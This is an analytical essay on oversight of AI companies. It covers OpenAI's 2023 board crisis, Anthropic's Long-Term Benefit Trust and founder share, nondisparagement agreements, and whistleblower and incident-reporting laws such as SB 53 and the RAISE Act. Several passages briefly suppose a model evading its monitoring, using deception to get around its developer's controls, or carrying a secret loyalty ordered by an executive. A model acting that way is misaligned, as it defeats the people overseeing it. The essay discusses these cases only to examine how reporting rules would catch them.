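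That review does not settle whether Altman misled the directors. Trust could have broken down because he did, or simply because the two sides had stopped getting along. OpenAI chose and paid the reviewer, and it never published the full report. The 2026 testimony tilts the evidence towards the directors. Murati said under oath that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she and Sutskever were colleagues who had worked together on the case against Altman, so their accounts are not fully independent.

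The verdict in Musk's case against OpenAI does not settle whether Altman was candid with the board in 2023 either. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about OpenAI's shift toward operating for profit.

The directors could have improved their chances without new legal powers. They could have insisted on regular reports from staff without Altman present, so that questioning staff would have looked routine. They could have prepared an account of the evidence to publish on the first day, which would have given employees more to consider than the value of their shares. They also needed a successor who would keep supporting the decision, since within days Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, wanted Altman back.

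### Two special shares at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to divide power over the company more deliberately. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its filing for a stock market listing, *Form S-1* (2026), describes two shares that carry no right to profits but give a great deal of control.

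Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

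The founders need to own very little of Anthropic to keep that vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly 10% between them, and will own about 2% once they have given away the 80% they have pledged. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting their 50.1% of the vote.

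The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary voting shares, known as Class A, and each Class A vote then counts about double. This would benefit the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he casts the votes of two charities that own shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

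### What the trust can stop

Two reports on the trust's power seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the trust acts through the directors it elects. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The table combines the filing's rules with Delaware company law, which requires the board and then the shareholders to approve a merger.

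| Decision | Who decides | Can the trust stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing or keeping the chief executive | The board | Yes, if its directors hold a majority and agree |
| Releasing a model | Management, supervised by the board | Only if its directors overrule management |
| Changing a model's training or instructions | Staff and management | Only if its directors find out and act |
| Merging with or selling to another company | The board, then shareholders | Yes, through its directors; the founders can also block it |
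| Electing the other directors | Mainly the founders | No |
| Shareholder proposals | Mainly the founders | No |
| Overruling the trust itself | The founders together with employees | Apparently not |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in Ya Libnan. All four must agree to outvote the other three. If each had an independent 10% chance of siding with the founders on a disputed question, the chance that none of them would is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The trust could remove a director who sided with the founders, but perhaps not before the model was released.

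A single vacancy is enough to deprive the trust of its majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The company's rules at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so he could have decided a three-to-three vote. Filling vacancies quickly is therefore as important to the trust's power as any clause in the filing.

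The last row of the table matters most in a crisis like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. A similar coalition of leaders and staff brought Altman back only after threatening to destroy the company. At Anthropic, it would have a formal way to prevail. But the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, because employees get a separate class of voting stock. Staff who believed the founders had deceived them could refuse to help.

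Some way to override trustees is useful because they can also be dishonest or captured, and they choose their own successors. The trust's original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described as "a kind of failsafe". An override controlled by a court or an outside body would guard against bad trustees without involving the leaders the trust is supposed to check.

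The trust would also face the commercial pressure that OpenAI's board faced. Google and the chip company Broadcom both bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered financing to pay for it, and Google can still provide another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Either company could make a decision by the trust expensive for Anthropic without voting against the trust.

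Like OpenAI's directors, the trustees and the people they elect need to know what the leaders are hiding. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both, so an employee could warn them about the founders without going to someone the founders can remove. But the trustees' backgrounds are in global health, security policy, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It would probably need its own technical advisers to recognise, for example, a secret loyalty that an executive had ordered built into a model.

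The founders' share expires once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become much more powerful after the people it was set up to check have left.

### Agreements that kept OpenAI's staff quiet

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, usually by bypassing one's superiors. It could have given OpenAI's directors better information, and it can alert a regulator when the directors are part of the problem. Companies can discourage it long before anyone has something to report.

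In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The promise was confidential, so people who signed could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

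Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back shares. Executives sign many documents without reading every line, so his signature does not prove that he knew. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

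In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to the authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. Terms like those alleged can deter employees even if a company never enforces them, because an employee deciding whether to speak can't know that it won't.

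### Legal protection for people who report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, bars companies from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting. The protection applies when employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to investigate.

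The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass reports to the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must keep it from that person. This rule is sensible, but the accused person's colleagues still receive the report.

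SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify. An engineer on another team who noticed an odd instruction in the training code might not, and neither would a contractor who rates answers or tests models. California's general whistleblower law protects more employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct, so it may not cover someone who reports an executive for doing something dangerous but legal.

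The European Union protects more people. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for anyone with a professional connection to an AI provider to report suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and an encrypted inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act, including employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. But the directive, too, applies to breaches of the law, so someone who reports a danger that the Act permits may not be protected.

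Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, when the US had no federal law written specifically for AI whistleblowers. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial danger from AI. Those who suffered retaliation could claim reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could take those rights away. The bill would therefore cover contractors, whom California's law leaves out, and reports of dangers that break no law, which the European rules may not cover.

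### When the company has to report on itself

States also require companies to report their own failures. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. Fines can reach $1 million in both states, and $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

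When a reporting deadline starts matters more than its length, although New York's is a fifth as long as California's. If staff notice on 1 March that a model has evaded its monitoring, the company's lawyers might take until 10 April to agree that this meets the legal definition. A report on 13 April would then meet a 72-hour deadline that began with the lawyers' conclusion. If "discovering" in California means the day staff noticed, the same report would be four weeks late there. A dishonest company could delay a deadline that depends on its lawyers' conclusion by keeping its investigation open, or avoid the deadline by never investigating.

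SB 53's definitions of an incident leave a lot out. One kind is an unauthorised change to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The edits to Grok's instructions in 2025 would not have counted, since nobody changed the weights and nobody was hurt. A secret loyalty might not count either, because a change ordered by the chief executive could pass as authorised. Another kind is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This kind requires no injury, but usually only the company has the evidence.

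A reporting duty still gives honest employees some leverage, because it makes it an offence for a manager to hide an incident, which would otherwise be lawful. An employee can report the offence to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects them even if the incident hurt nobody. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may uncover some unreported incidents, but the developer chooses the auditor.

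### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Nobody has enough cases from AI companies to measure how well whistleblowing works there. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, where leaders also deceive their overseers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

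Financial rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. The Act applies especially often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the gap may overstate the effect of rewards.

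These figures cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2024), by the same three researchers, uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds usually stay hidden. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which uncovered far more misconduct than normal. The researchers concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in ordinary times. If so, employees who reveal 17% of detected frauds would reveal about 6% of all frauds.

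Since 2011, the SEC has run a programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies whose employees became eligible for such rewards with companies whose employees could already earn them under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% in the first group. The comparison depends on the two groups otherwise following similar trends, but it measures deterrence, which cannot be measured by counting the frauds that were exposed.

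*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the effect of larger rewards using differences in how generously US courts treated whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Where whistleblowers could expect more money, they filed more lawsuits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of cases ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

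AI safety laws offer no comparable reward. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be only $100,000 to $300,000. The fine would also fall short of the SEC's threshold, which is more than $1 million. An AI researcher with several million dollars in shares would lose far more if their report damaged the company. To give researchers a strong financial reason to report, lawmakers would have to raise the fines or pay rewards from another source.

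The SEC's whistleblower programme can apply to AI companies, but it covers only breaches of securities law. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, an employee might qualify for a reward by showing that the company had lied to investors about a safety problem, but would not qualify by showing that it had honestly disclosed a terrible risk and carried on.

### Retaliation, false alarms and secrets

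Of the employees named as whistleblowers in the cases Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. A ban on retaliation helps whistleblowers only after they have been punished, and a lawsuit can take years.

Financial security seems to help people speak up. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when their state increased unemployment benefits. Benefits of that size would mean little to an AI researcher with valuable shares. A closer equivalent would be a rule that whistleblowers continue to earn shares while their case is pending.

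Companies worry about false and trivial reports, and the SEC does receive many. It counted about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff could not read that many reports carefully, but it could group reports from the same person and start with those from people who had access to what they describe. The law can also protect only people who have reasonable cause for their report, as SB 53 does. This denies protection to someone who invents a danger, without punishing an honest mistake.

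A mistaken accusation can do harm. OpenAI's directors acted on a document they had not fully checked, and Sutskever later regretted his part in what followed. An outside investigator who could interview staff in confidence before the board voted might have strengthened the case or shown it was weak.

Disputes over leaks can be hard to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns. Both reasons could have played a part, and a company that wants to remove a critic can often find some breach of confidentiality.

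Model weights and security details could help a foreign state, so there are good reasons to limit what employees can publish. As a partial answer, US law has since 2016 given people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 likewise protects reports to officials but not to journalists.

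The trade secrets rule protects people who report suspected offences, but it still gives no clear protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Lawmakers could extend the rule to cover serious risks and name an office with secure systems and technically trained staff to receive the reports. The office would need enough power over the company to act on what it learned. Otherwise, an employee risking a career to report a danger would have little reason to go there instead of to a newspaper.
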